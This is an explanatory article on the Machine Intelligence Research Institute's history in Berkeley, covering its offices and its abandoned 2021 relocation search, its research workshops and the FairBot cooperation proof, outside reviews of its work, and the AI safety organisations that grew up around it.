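# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley: offices, workshops, local influence and the turn to policy

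## How did MIRI come to Berkeley, and why did it stay?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI says it was the first organisation to do technical work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. It spent much of the 2010s on mathematical research. Since 2023 it has put policy and public communication first, and it now argues that AI development should stop until somebody has solved alignment. It remains small, and spent about $7.7 million in 2025, half of it on salaries, according to its *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

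MIRI did not start in Berkeley, and in 2021 it came close to leaving. It did not start out worried about AI either.

### From Georgia to California

The founders set up the organisation on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The "singularity" was a hoped-for moment when machines smarter than people would begin to transform the world, and the institute aimed to bring them about sooner. Yudkowsky changed his mind over the next three years. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an outside chronology, describes him as realising that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

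The break was probably less clean than this suggests. From the beginning, the institute's tax forms gave its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and by June 2001 it had released a document called *Creating Friendly AI*. But Yudkowsky came to give more weight to how such an AI would behave, and MIRI says it decided in these years to put most of its research into alignment (a word that came into use more than a decade later).

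The institute produced little in its early years. It launched a programming language, Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. That April, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and some "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract them. The institute found its director first, with Tyler Emerson taking the post in March 2004. On 2 February 2005, it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area.

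Timelines gives no reason for the move, but the institute gained funding and an audience within about a year. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06, joined the institute's board of advisors that February, and remained an important funder until 2015. The first Singularity Summit, a conference on AI and other future technologies, took place at Stanford University in May 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as its co-founders and gives the usual attendance as over 800. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) still describes the organisation as a nonprofit corporation registered in Georgia and operating in California.

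Between 2006 and 2012 the institute put much of its effort into finding people. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, at first for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started. In February 2009 he used those posts to seed a forum, LessWrong, and the social and intellectual network that formed around the forum and his writings became known as the rationalist community. In its review of 2009 the institute called LessWrong "a key venue" for recruitment, and noted that many participants in its new Visiting Fellows Program had first come across the institute there. Several of the larger donors first encountered the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which he began to publish in 2010.

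In November 2009 Amy Willey Labenz, an intern at the institute, uncovered an embezzlement. The institute made her its chief compliance officer a month later and reported $118,803 in theft for the year.

It is unclear exactly when the institute settled in Berkeley. Accounts of the 2005 move place it in Silicon Valley, across the bay. It was in Berkeley by January 2011, when Martin Kaste of NPR reported that its offices were four apartments downtown.

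### An office by the campus

Luke Muehlhauser, who turned the institute towards research, arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He inherited an organisation with a weak reputation among careful donors. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explained publicly why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute.

That year the institute handed over most of its outreach. A new nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), took over its training in reasoning. CFAR, which was called "Rationality Group" until the spring of 2012, runs workshops on clear thinking. Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation, bought the Summit and announced the purchase on 6 December.

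As part of that sale, the institute agreed to give up its name, because people could easily confuse the Singularity Institute with Singularity University. On 30 January 2013 it announced that it was now MIRI. It had looked for a general name, it explained, partly because researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". Giving up the Summit and the rationality training is better evidence of MIRI's priorities than the new name, which was part of a commercial agreement. MIRI described what remained as "a singular focus on research", and in April 2013 Muehlhauser confirmed that it would put less effort into outreach and more into mathematics.

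MIRI needed more space for research workshops. It had held its first week-long one in November 2012 and planned more, but for several months in 2013 it shared an office with CFAR on the edge of the city that it called "much-too-small". At the end of June the two organisations moved downtown to the third floor of 2030 Addison Street. The building is half a block from the Downtown Berkeley station on BART, the regional rail system, and two blocks from the University of California campus.

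MIRI liked the location partly because being near the university would make it easier to get to know professors and students. It pointed out that Berkeley ranked fifth in the world in mathematics and first in mathematical logic. The logic ranking was more relevant, because MIRI's workshops at the time were titled "Logic, Probability, and Reflection". The other reasons concerned CFAR, which MIRI called its "child organization". The two could share equipment such as printers and use each other's space for short periods, such as during a week-long MIRI workshop, and the people around each organisation would meet. A workshop began on 8 July, little more than a week after the move.

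These are good reasons for choosing that building, but they explain the choice of city less well, because MIRI had already been in Berkeley for at least two and a half years. By 2013 its staff and its sister organisation were there.

MIRI's later addresses come mostly from its tax filings. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, Civic Intelligence's summary of the 2014 return, lists MIRI still at 2030 Addison Street but on the seventh floor, and the site gives the same address for the following year. By November 2019, when MIRI filed its 2018 return, its address was 2036 Bancroft Way, according to Civic Intelligence. The filings don't give reasons or exact dates for these moves, but all the addresses share the same Berkeley postcode.

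### Nine months of looking elsewhere

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, MIRI moved most of its operations from Berkeley to more rural areas, where many of its researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported "surprisingly large benefits" from living somewhere quiet with a number of colleagues. Research and coordination felt faster, and daily life had some of the intensity of a good research retreat. MIRI had expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020 but spent slightly more than $7.4 million, largely because it relocated staff and took precautions against the virus.

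In October 2020 a MIRI employee told the rationalist community that the organisation was seriously considering a move, either abroad (most likely to Canada) or to another part of the United States. The main candidates were the area around Toronto, New Hampshire and other parts of the American north-east. Staff were weighing factors such as air quality, reliable electricity, ease of immigration and the risk of nuclear attack. In its December update, MIRI also complained about the Bay Area's housing crisis, "other governance failures" and aspects of the local culture. Many staff had already left town, it added, so a permanent move would be easier than in a normal year. MIRI gave particular weight to whether researchers would find a place comfortable, because it expected comfort to improve their work.

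In early May 2021, *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, a post asking rationalists for advice, said that MIRI was moving "with high probability" and might well choose a site within six weeks.

MIRI wanted a campus, or at least a building or two with the land and the legal right to put up more, on at least 20 acres and ideally more than 50. The property had to be calm and close to nature, with paths where researchers could walk and think, yet within driving distance of restaurants, company and an airport. Staff had to be able to start work there soon, without six months of construction first. MIRI wanted the surrounding town to be walkable, affordable, safe and friendly to LGBTQ people. It also wanted an area where sharp tax increases and unrest were unlikely, and where no level of government seemed likely to turn strongly against technologists.

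Very few places met all of these requirements. MIRI's searchers spent hundreds of hours cutting long lists of candidates down to 30 promising parts of the country. They had heard good things about Madison, Wisconsin, for instance, but found no suitable property on the market there. Two sites remained as possible campuses.

The first site was near Bellingham, Washington, a coastal town of 90,000 people between Seattle and Vancouver. The property was in a quiet forest full of trails, and homes in Bellingham cost about 40 per cent as much per square foot as homes in Berkeley. The town was lively and had direct flights to Oakland, but its winters were dark and wet. The other site was near Peekskill, New York, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, 65 to 75 minutes by train from New York City. Peekskill itself was duller, but its attraction was its access to the city. The post described a possible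 chain of rationalist communities along the railway, from very rural to very urban. A major drawback was Lyme disease, which is carried by ticks, because the people moving there planned to think while walking in the woods.

MIRI was also interested in the part of New Hampshire nearest Boston, the Austin, Texas, area, and Reno, Nevada, though it had not found a campus in any of them. Toronto was no longer a leading candidate, but MIRI said it was still open to arguments for Canada. According to the post, MIRI was about equally likely to choose a rural campus like the Bellingham or Peekskill sites as to give up on that idea for something more like an office building in a city such as Reno.

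The most substantial objection concerned hiring. One commenter felt "pretty bad" about both leading sites because they were so far from major cities. The commenter was speaking personally and not for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had given MIRI $4.38 million in 2020. The commenter thought people with working partners were the most likely to turn MIRI down, since two careers are much easier to fit into a large metropolitan area. Another reader replied that staff could reach Peekskill from New York on trains running against the rush hour, and that working from home a few days a week would help. People who had lived upstate were less sure, and warned that an hour to Grand Central station means about two hours to one's final destination.

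The objection was strong because easier recruitment was one of the Bay Area's main advantages. In the same community's wider debate about where to live, defenders of the Bay had argued that MIRI could attract a top programmer there more easily than to most other places, even with its high rents. In another comment on the relocation post, a reader complained that MIRI's official explanations barely discussed the harm to recruitment and to the community MIRI would leave behind.

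On 28 June 2021 Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the search, announced that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area "unless a new impetus comes along". The main reason was uncertainty about strategy. MIRI had conceded in December that its principal line of research had largely failed, and it no longer knew what kind of organisation it would be in two or five years. It was unwilling to make a large upfront investment in a campus that might not suit its future plans. The two favoured locations had also lost some of their appeal. Bellingham had come to seem too isolated, as well as too dark in winter, and MIRI was still looking into the risk of Lyme disease around Peekskill when it ended the search.

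MIRI stayed mainly because leaving was expensive and its plans were unsettled. In explaining the decision, Borgeson did not praise Berkeley or withdraw any of the complaints about housing and governance. The explanation also does not mention the university or its logicians, which had figured prominently in 2013. Hiring is not among the stated reasons either, though Borgeson called the readers' feedback important and isolation is a worry closely related to hiring.

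### A looser tie

Although MIRI stayed in Berkeley, Borgeson said that over the next year it would try placing less emphasis on work from its base there, and that it expected some staff to live and work elsewhere.

MIRI's office kept changing. An undated directory entry, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, puts MIRI in a suite at 2150 Shattuck Avenue, Berkeley. The address probably dates from around the end of 2022, when MIRI held close to the $23.8 million in assets that the entry lists. MIRI received some of its Berkeley office space as a donation, which its *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) values at $32,530 for 2022 and $224,584 for 2023, without naming the donor. The accounts for 2024 list no donated space, but they include a lease of several years and $281,572 of improvements to the premises.

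The audits give no street address for this leased office, and MIRI's tax return for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), lists only a private mailbox on Market Street in San Francisco. MIRI's auditors continued to address their reports to Berkeley, so the mailbox doesn't show that MIRI had moved. In 2026 Built In's *Technical Governance Researcher*, a listing for a job at MIRI studying AI policy, described the post as in-office in Berkeley. The lease runs into 2027. MIRI shares the space, and in 2025 it collected $243,975 in office-sharing fees, about half of what it spent on rent and occupancy.

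## What happened at MIRI's workshops, and what came of them?

According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, the institute held 27 research workshops between November 2012 and July 2018, all in Berkeley except for one in Oxford. Four people attended the first, most had a dozen participants or fewer, and none had more than 20.

| Workshops | Number | Dates | Length | People at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
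| Logic, Probability, and Reflection | 9 | Nov 2012 – Nov 2016 | 3 days to 3 weeks | 4–13 |
| Introductory workshops | 6 | May – Aug 2015 | 3 days | 9–11 |
| Colloquium workshops | 4 | May – June 2016 | 1–2 days | 14–20 |
| Machine Learning and AI Safety | 4 | Aug 2016 – Apr 2017 | 2–3 days | 8–17 |
| Other topics | 4 | Apr 2016 – July 2018 | 2–3 days | 8–13 |

Most of the workshops concerned the mathematics that MIRI came to call Agent Foundations. The aim was to describe how an ideal reasoner should think and make decisions, before anybody built a very powerful one. MIRI argued that without such a description, designers would make mistakes, and that even those that looked small early on could leave a system extremely hard to align.

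One branch of the research, decision theory, was about how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice or run copies of it. Another, logical uncertainty, was about what probability to give a mathematical statement that nobody has had time to check, such as a claim about a very distant digit of pi. A third, reflection, was about how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself, including more capable successors.

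### The first workshops

The first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection ran from 11 to 18 November 2012. Yudkowsky worked with two Google engineers, Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, and with Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley. They used probabilities in place of truth to get partly around a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, which shows that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own truth. Their non-constructive proof showed that a suitable set of probabilities existed but gave no way to calculate them.

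The second workshop, in April 2013, lasted three weeks. MIRI (2013) planned to bring in eight more researchers for the first nine days and then let the original four continue alone. Week-long workshops followed in Berkeley in July, September and December, and in Oxford in November, for a total of six by the end of 2013. The July group's main result was that a method that learns to be certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property" can end up giving zero probability to true statements of a slightly more complex form.

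Participants were mostly mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers, with a few philosophers. Some had spent years discussing these problems online. MIRI also invited applications from anyone with "a strong mathematics background". By December, attendance had grown to 13 people, including the mathematical physicist John Baez. The seventh workshop, in May 2014, went back to a smaller group of nine, all of whom had attended before.

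The best record of how participants spent their time at a workshop is from April 2013. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), based on conversations with many of the people involved, traces one paper from its origins to publication. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician from Madison, Wisconsin, began with a tutorial on his program for playing a simple game. The others altered it until they had a general class of such programs. Barasz and Herreshoff then wrote software to check how any two of these programs would play against each other. Near the end, Christiano devised the program that became "in some sense the 'star'" of the paper.

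### Two programs that cooperate by proof

The game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The workshop studied a version in which the players are computer programs that play once and can read each other's source code.

Earlier researchers had found a program that could cooperate safely under these rules by cooperating only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. But two such programs written in slightly different ways will defect against each other. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because the opponent may be simulating the first program, in which case neither simulation ever finishes.

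In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

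The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, determines which one happens. It says that if a formal system containing Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence "if this system proves X, then X is true", then the system can also prove X itself.

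F and G are two FairBots, written differently. A is the statement "F cooperates with G", and B is the statement "G cooperates with F". The symbol □ means "Peano arithmetic proves that".

1. F cooperates if it finds a proof that G will, so □B → A. For the same reason, □A → B.
2. If proofs of both statements exist, both statements are therefore true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anybody who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each half. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
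4. Everything so far follows from the two programs' code and elementary logic, so Peano arithmetic can prove line 3 for itself.
5. Line 3 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as X. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
6. Each program, searching for a proof that the other cooperates, finds one. Both cooperate.

The two outcomes are not symmetrical, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. The argument also holds when the two programs are written in different languages, and even when their axioms differ in some ways. A real program cannot search forever, but one that checks every proof up to a fixed length will behave the same way if the limit is high enough, though it would be extremely slow.

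FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and score more. Christiano contributed PrudentBot, which adds a second check and cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof uses slightly stronger axioms, which include the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

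Only part of this came from the workshop. Vladimir Slepnev, another Google engineer, who was not there in April, first proved that two FairBots cooperate, as Barasz and colleagues acknowledge. LaVictoire had started a draft in September 2012, after visiting the Bay Area for a CFAR workshop, where he sought out Yudkowsky, Christiano and others. The April meeting added the general class of programs, the checking software and PrudentBot, and LaVictoire described the paper as one of three projects to come out of the meeting. At a later workshop, in September, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that one minor claim was much harder to prove than LaVictoire had thought, and LaVictoire eventually cut it.

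"Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem" was accepted for a workshop at AAAI-14, a major AI conference. In *New Paper* (2014), MIRI calls it "essentially a shortened version" of the longer paper.

LaVictoire called the setting "a toy universe" for studying decision theory, which seems right. Löb's theorem turned out to be useful in the prisoner's dilemma, but MIRI's interest in it was broader. The theorem implies that an AI that acts only on what it can prove cannot use its own axioms to show, in general, that whatever they prove is true, so it struggles to justify trusting a successor that reasons the same way. MIRI called this the "Löbian obstacle", and participants at several early workshops worked on it.

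### Bringing in newcomers

In 2015 MIRI began teaching its problems to newcomers. It ran six three-day introductory workshops between May and August. Three covered decision theory, two logical uncertainty and one reflection. At each, researchers from different backgrounds discussed open problems and started projects together. In July CFAR ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows program, which lasted almost three weeks.

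The following year MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute hosted a larger event, the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, which ran for 22 days at MIRI's office. More than 50 people came from 25 institutions, with about 15 present on a typical day, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, opened a programme of 17 talks. Four workshops covered transparency, resistance to errors, how to specify what people want, and how agents deal with one another. Attendees thought the colloquium needed more structure, and MIRI decided to run shorter, more focused events.

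The colloquium also reflected a change in MIRI's research. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second research programme, on the safety of systems descended from current machine learning. Four workshops on machine learning followed in Berkeley between August 2016 and April 2017. Their subjects included Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once somebody optimises for it, and how to discourage an AI from causing side effects.

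The programme soon lost the people who ran it. According to Timelines, MIRI cut back its machine learning research in July 2017 because LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor had left and Andrew Critch had taken leave. LaVictoire and Taylor had attended all four machine learning workshops, and MIRI held no more of them.

The last workshop on MIRI's list, held on 20–22 July 2018, was for research interns from MIRI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. MIRI gives no reason for ending the series. By then it was pursuing new engineering-heavy research, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its research private by default. That policy would have made open-ended research with visitors harder, though it may not be why the workshops stopped.

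### Retreats on the coast

By then MIRI was putting more effort into AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a different sort of workshop that it ran with CFAR. They held the first in February 2018, seven more that year, and many in 2019. Participants met at the MIRI office and travelled two hours to Bodega Bay, on the Pacific coast, where the workshops took place in a former bed-and-breakfast that CFAR used.

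The workshops lasted four days. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes days of talks, classes, discussions and walks, with frequent breaks, followed by evenings of games, conversation or a night hike. Staff from MIRI and CFAR taught reasoning techniques and covered AI forecasting and possible lines of research. The workshops drew participants largely from groups whose style of thinking seemed suited to the subject, such as functional programmers, who build software out of mathematical functions.

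The Summer Fellows program continued as a longer, more mathematical counterpart. In June 2016 it took 14 people, from undergraduates to assistant professors, for 16 days. They spent four days on a CFAR retreat, two on a course in MIRI's research and three working on problems, much like at a research workshop. The final days included forecasting practice and individual meetings with MIRI researchers. The 2018 fellows met in Bodega Bay from 27 June to 14 July (colm, 2018, *AI Summer Fellows Program*).

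MIRI paid for the computer scientists' food, lodging and travel from anywhere in the world, and the 2018 fellowship was also free. Donors covered some of the cost. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the fellows program and the computer scientist workshops among the planned uses of a $2.65 million grant to MIRI in 2019. MIRI names an outside sponsor for only one of its research workshops, the April 2017 meeting, which the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* partly funded.

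The last of the computer scientist workshops took place in early 2020, before the pandemic, and by 2023 MIRI had no active plans for more. In 2024 it also ended MIRIx, which reimbursed groups in cities from Canberra to Zagreb for running their own workshops. MIRI's next fellowship was on a different subject, technical governance, meaning how governments could monitor and enforce limits on AI. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) invited applications in December 2025 for eight weeks of research. Fellows would receive $1,200 a week and work remotely after an opening week in Berkeley.

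### Who stayed

MIRI said it paid for MIRIx partly to find people to invite to its main workshops and people to hire.

The workshops' clearest success was Nate Soares, who was working at Google when he attended his first one in December 2013. MIRI announced the following March that it had hired him, and he became executive director in June 2015. By MIRI's count, the 2015 Summer Fellows program produced one full-time and two part-time researchers.

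The participant lists suggest that the research workshops did at least as much for recruitment. At least nine people are listed first under another employer or university and later as MIRI researchers or staff. They include Soares, LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Scott Garrabrant, who came to an introductory workshop in May 2015 from the University of California, Los Angeles. Some might have joined anyway. LaVictoire, for example, had been working on MIRI's problems for about a year before his first research workshop. But nine is a large number for an organisation that employed only a handful of researchers.

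These recruits also produced MIRI's best-known mathematical result. In September 2016 Garrabrant, Soares, Critch, Taylor and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen released "Logical Induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anybody has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices, set so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. All five had attended at least one MIRI workshop before the paper came out.

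### Outside judgements

MIRI published little through ordinary academic channels, so few outsiders could assess it. Open Philanthropy made the most thorough attempt in 2016, when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI.

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Seven computer science professors, one graduate student and four technical advisers, including Christiano, reviewed the written papers. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although one paper on self-reference in proof-checking software impressed its reviewer. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

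The advisers had more serious doubts about the work's relevance. Most didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. That scenario looks far more likely now than it did then.

Open Philanthropy's review covered only part of what the workshops had produced. Open Philanthropy had asked for recent work and preferred results by newer staff, partly to avoid papers that Christiano had worked on. This excluded the cooperation result and everything else from 2012 to 2014. Some of the advisers who judged the work already had ties to MIRI. Christiano had attended five of the first seven workshops, and Dewey two. Christiano tended to be the most favourable of the advisers, which could reflect a better understanding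 of the work or just a longer association with it.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations". It had considered $1.5 million a year. It was unsure of its assessment, and it credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and drawing researchers into the field. It also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had put mainstream AI researchers off the subject.

MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable. It had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. But it pointed out that two of the papers the reviewers had thought unimportant led directly to logical induction, which was still unpublished. It suggested that reviewers may have failed to foresee this because MIRI had explained the work badly, or because the work's importance was hard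 to judge from the papers alone.

In July 2017 Dewey published a longer critique, which Timelines lists among the outside reviews of MIRI. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he could find no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anybody fix or design a working AI system. He also thought that more AI researchers would have taken up the research if it were very promising. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He put the chance that MIRI's approach would prove very helpful, even if it matured, at around 10 per cent. He thought this was high enough for somebody to pursue the approach, but not for MIRI to expand its work on it.

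Soares replied that MIRI wanted the kind of general understanding that probability theory gives people who build machine learning systems, and did not expect each theorem to prevent a particular failure. He argued that an AI that reasons about the physical world will have to cope with logical uncertainty, so its designers should understand how that works. Dewey's point about the lack of practical examples was harder to answer, because Soares's examples were of older theory that had proved useful, not of MIRI's own.

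Three months later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of "Logical Induction", and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, since it had by then made several others in the field. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but that it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One favourable review is thin support for a sevenfold larger grant, and Open Philanthropy said it would not generally fund a laboratory on that basis alone, but here it was betting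 on an unusual approach that few other funders would support.

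## How far did the local AI safety community grow up around MIRI?

MIRI and CFAR brought many of the first people who worried about AI to Berkeley, and some of them went on to start or revive other organisations. But the Bay Area would probably have become a centre for AI safety anyway, because of its universities, technology companies and donors. MIRI's presence better explains why so much of the work is in Berkeley rather than San Francisco.

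### People who came for MIRI

The revival of LessWrong, which had faded by the mid-2010s, is the clearest case. Oliver Habryka, who led the revival, and a collaborator who writes as Vaniver both moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and CFAR were there. Vaniver arrived in October 2016 to work for MIRI, and would have moved only for an organisation of that kind. Habryka committed to the project around the turn of the year, and thinks he very likely would not have started it if he had not known Vaniver socially.

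Vaniver himself is more qualified. He did the groundwork while living in Texas, although he flew in for CFAR reunions and other gatherings. Living in the same city made it much easier to meet everyone with a stake in the forum, but he was unsure whether video calls would have worked too.

By 2020 the community was much larger than MIRI. One MIRI employee estimated that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic, based on about 30 shared houses in Berkeley and eight in San Francisco. When MIRI was considering its move, the same employee and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow it to rural New Hampshire. The rural location would have put many people off, but the low number also suggests that most were by then staying for jobs and friends that did not depend on MIRI.

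Nobody can test how the wider rationalist community would have developed without its Berkeley hub, but Habryka suspected that it would basically not exist. Vaniver thought that groups would have formed in the Bay Area, New York, Boston and Seattle even if MIRI had always been in Oxford, but that the Bay Area group might have centred on San Francisco.

Some MIRI staff also moved to other organisations. Luke Muehlhauser left in 2015 to become a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Andrew Critch founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. He later worked at the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

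BERI then became one of MIRI's funders. It gave MIRI $600,000 in 2019 and $300,000 in March 2020, according to Timelines. MIRI had expected $600,000 the second time and had to lower its estimate of its reserves. The 2020 grant was about 4 per cent of MIRI's spending that year, so BERI's support was useful, but MIRI did not depend on it.

### The university, the companies and the donors

The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in 2016 under Stuart Russell, who had taught at Berkeley since long before MIRI arrived. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.6 million for the center over five years and gave MIRI $500,000, less than a tenth as much.

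MIRI had some influence on Russell's field before then. The third edition of his textbook, published in December 2009, discussed "Friendly AI" and cited Yudkowsky. Russell and CHAI's interns also took part in MIRI events, and the two organisations were sometimes partners. But CHAI was not an offshoot of MIRI. It had its own professors, at Berkeley and several other universities, and its own approach, which is to build machines that learn what people want by observing them.

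The best outside description of the local scene is a guide for newcomers that two local organisers, ES and Vaidehi, wrote in the summer of 2022. They wrote it for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. They attributed the Bay Area's importance partly to the organisations that started there, including MIRI. A reader corrected them, pointing out that MIRI had started elsewhere and, like GiveWell, had moved to be closer to its funders. The reader added that the Bay Area was probably the world's leading region for AI research, so anyone starting from scratch would have good reason to put safety organisations there. Another reader thought the area would have become the main hub even if MIRI had never come.

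These arguments are persuasive about the region but less so about Berkeley. OpenAI, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and GiveWell all had offices in San Francisco in 2022. The Berkeley organisations listed in the guide were MIRI, CFAR, CHAI, Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, the company behind LessWrong. Only CHAI belonged to the university. The others had roots in MIRI or the community around it, so MIRI probably helped draw the field to Berkeley.

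### Two shared offices

MIRI (2024) says that in 2021–22 it helped set up "a co-working space and related infrastructure" for groups such as Redwood Research. This was almost certainly Constellation, in downtown Berkeley, though MIRI does not name it. Redwood Research ran Constellation and named MIRI among the organisations whose staff often worked there. Redwood also described it as a space "we created", so MIRI probably had a supporting role.

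Redwood Research is a nonprofit that runs experiments on AI systems to find ways to make them safer. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, previously worked at MIRI, according to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Shlegeris told his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that when Redwood started in mid-2021, the AI safety field consisted of "basically MIRI" and some scattered academics and graduate students. He said MIRI had by then "kind of given up on" the research he had worked on there.

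Redwood got an experienced leader from MIRI, but its methods came from elsewhere, and its work was very different from MIRI's mathematics. Its first project tried to stop a language model from describing injuries when it continued pieces of fan fiction. In December 2021 it brought about 40 people to Berkeley for three weeks of intensive training in machine learning. MIRI admired the new organisation and often sent it applicants who did not fit MIRI's "unusual and constrained" research.

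By July 2022, Constellation had staff from about ten organisations besides Redwood, including MIRI, AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy, which paid Redwood for the use of the space. Good Ventures' *Constellation* records a $3 million grant for the office in May 2023, when people from roughly 20 organisations used it. Constellation has since separated from Redwood, and Nate Thomas, Redwood's co-founder and first chief executive, now leads it (Redwood Research, *Nate Thomas*). According to a job advertisement on The Impact Job, more than 200 people from dozens of organisations use the space each week. As of 2026, Constellation also offers fellowships, residencies and an incubator for new groups.

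The LessWrong team opened a second space, the Lightcone Offices, in August 2021, aimed more at independent researchers and small projects. Each month Lightcone spent about $70,000 on rent and $35,000 on food and drink. It estimates that 500 to 600 people used the offices before they closed in March 2023. Lightcone then concentrated on Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus that it rents out for conferences and training programmes. MIRI has been a customer, and the advertisement *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* includes praise from Alex Vermeer, a MIRI manager.

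### AI Impacts

AI Impacts is the project with the closest formal tie to MIRI. Katja Grace founded it with Paul Christiano in 2014. It collects evidence on questions such as when human-level AI might arrive and how much warning people would have.

AI Impacts has no legal entity of its own, so MIRI acts as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering its money. Donors to AI Impacts give to MIRI, which sets the money aside for the project. In December 2016 AI Impacts received $32,000 for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts* (2017) and Good Ventures' *AI Impacts*. The grant presumably went through MIRI, since Open Philanthropy describes its renewal, worth $100,000 over two years, as going to AI Impacts "via" MIRI. A later grant of $50,000 also went through MIRI.

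Most of AI Impacts' recorded funding came from organisations other than MIRI. By July 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it more than $450,000 and the Future Fund $250,000, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. MIRI did not always provide its office space either. AI Impacts had people at Constellation in 2022, and by early 2023 its main office was at the Lightcone Offices.

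AI Impacts still describes itself as "based at" MIRI. In October 2023 AI Impacts had four full-time staff, but it now lists all four as past contributors. Grace is the only remaining researcher, with two people in support roles. MIRI now seems to be mainly the project's legal and financial home.

AI Impacts is best known for its surveys of AI researchers. Grace and John Salvatier, also of AI Impacts, ran the first with three researchers at Oxford and Yale. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (about 21 per cent) replied. The results appeared on 24 May 2017 as "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", and more than twenty news articles mentioned the paper.

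The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, and a 10 per cent chance within nine. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

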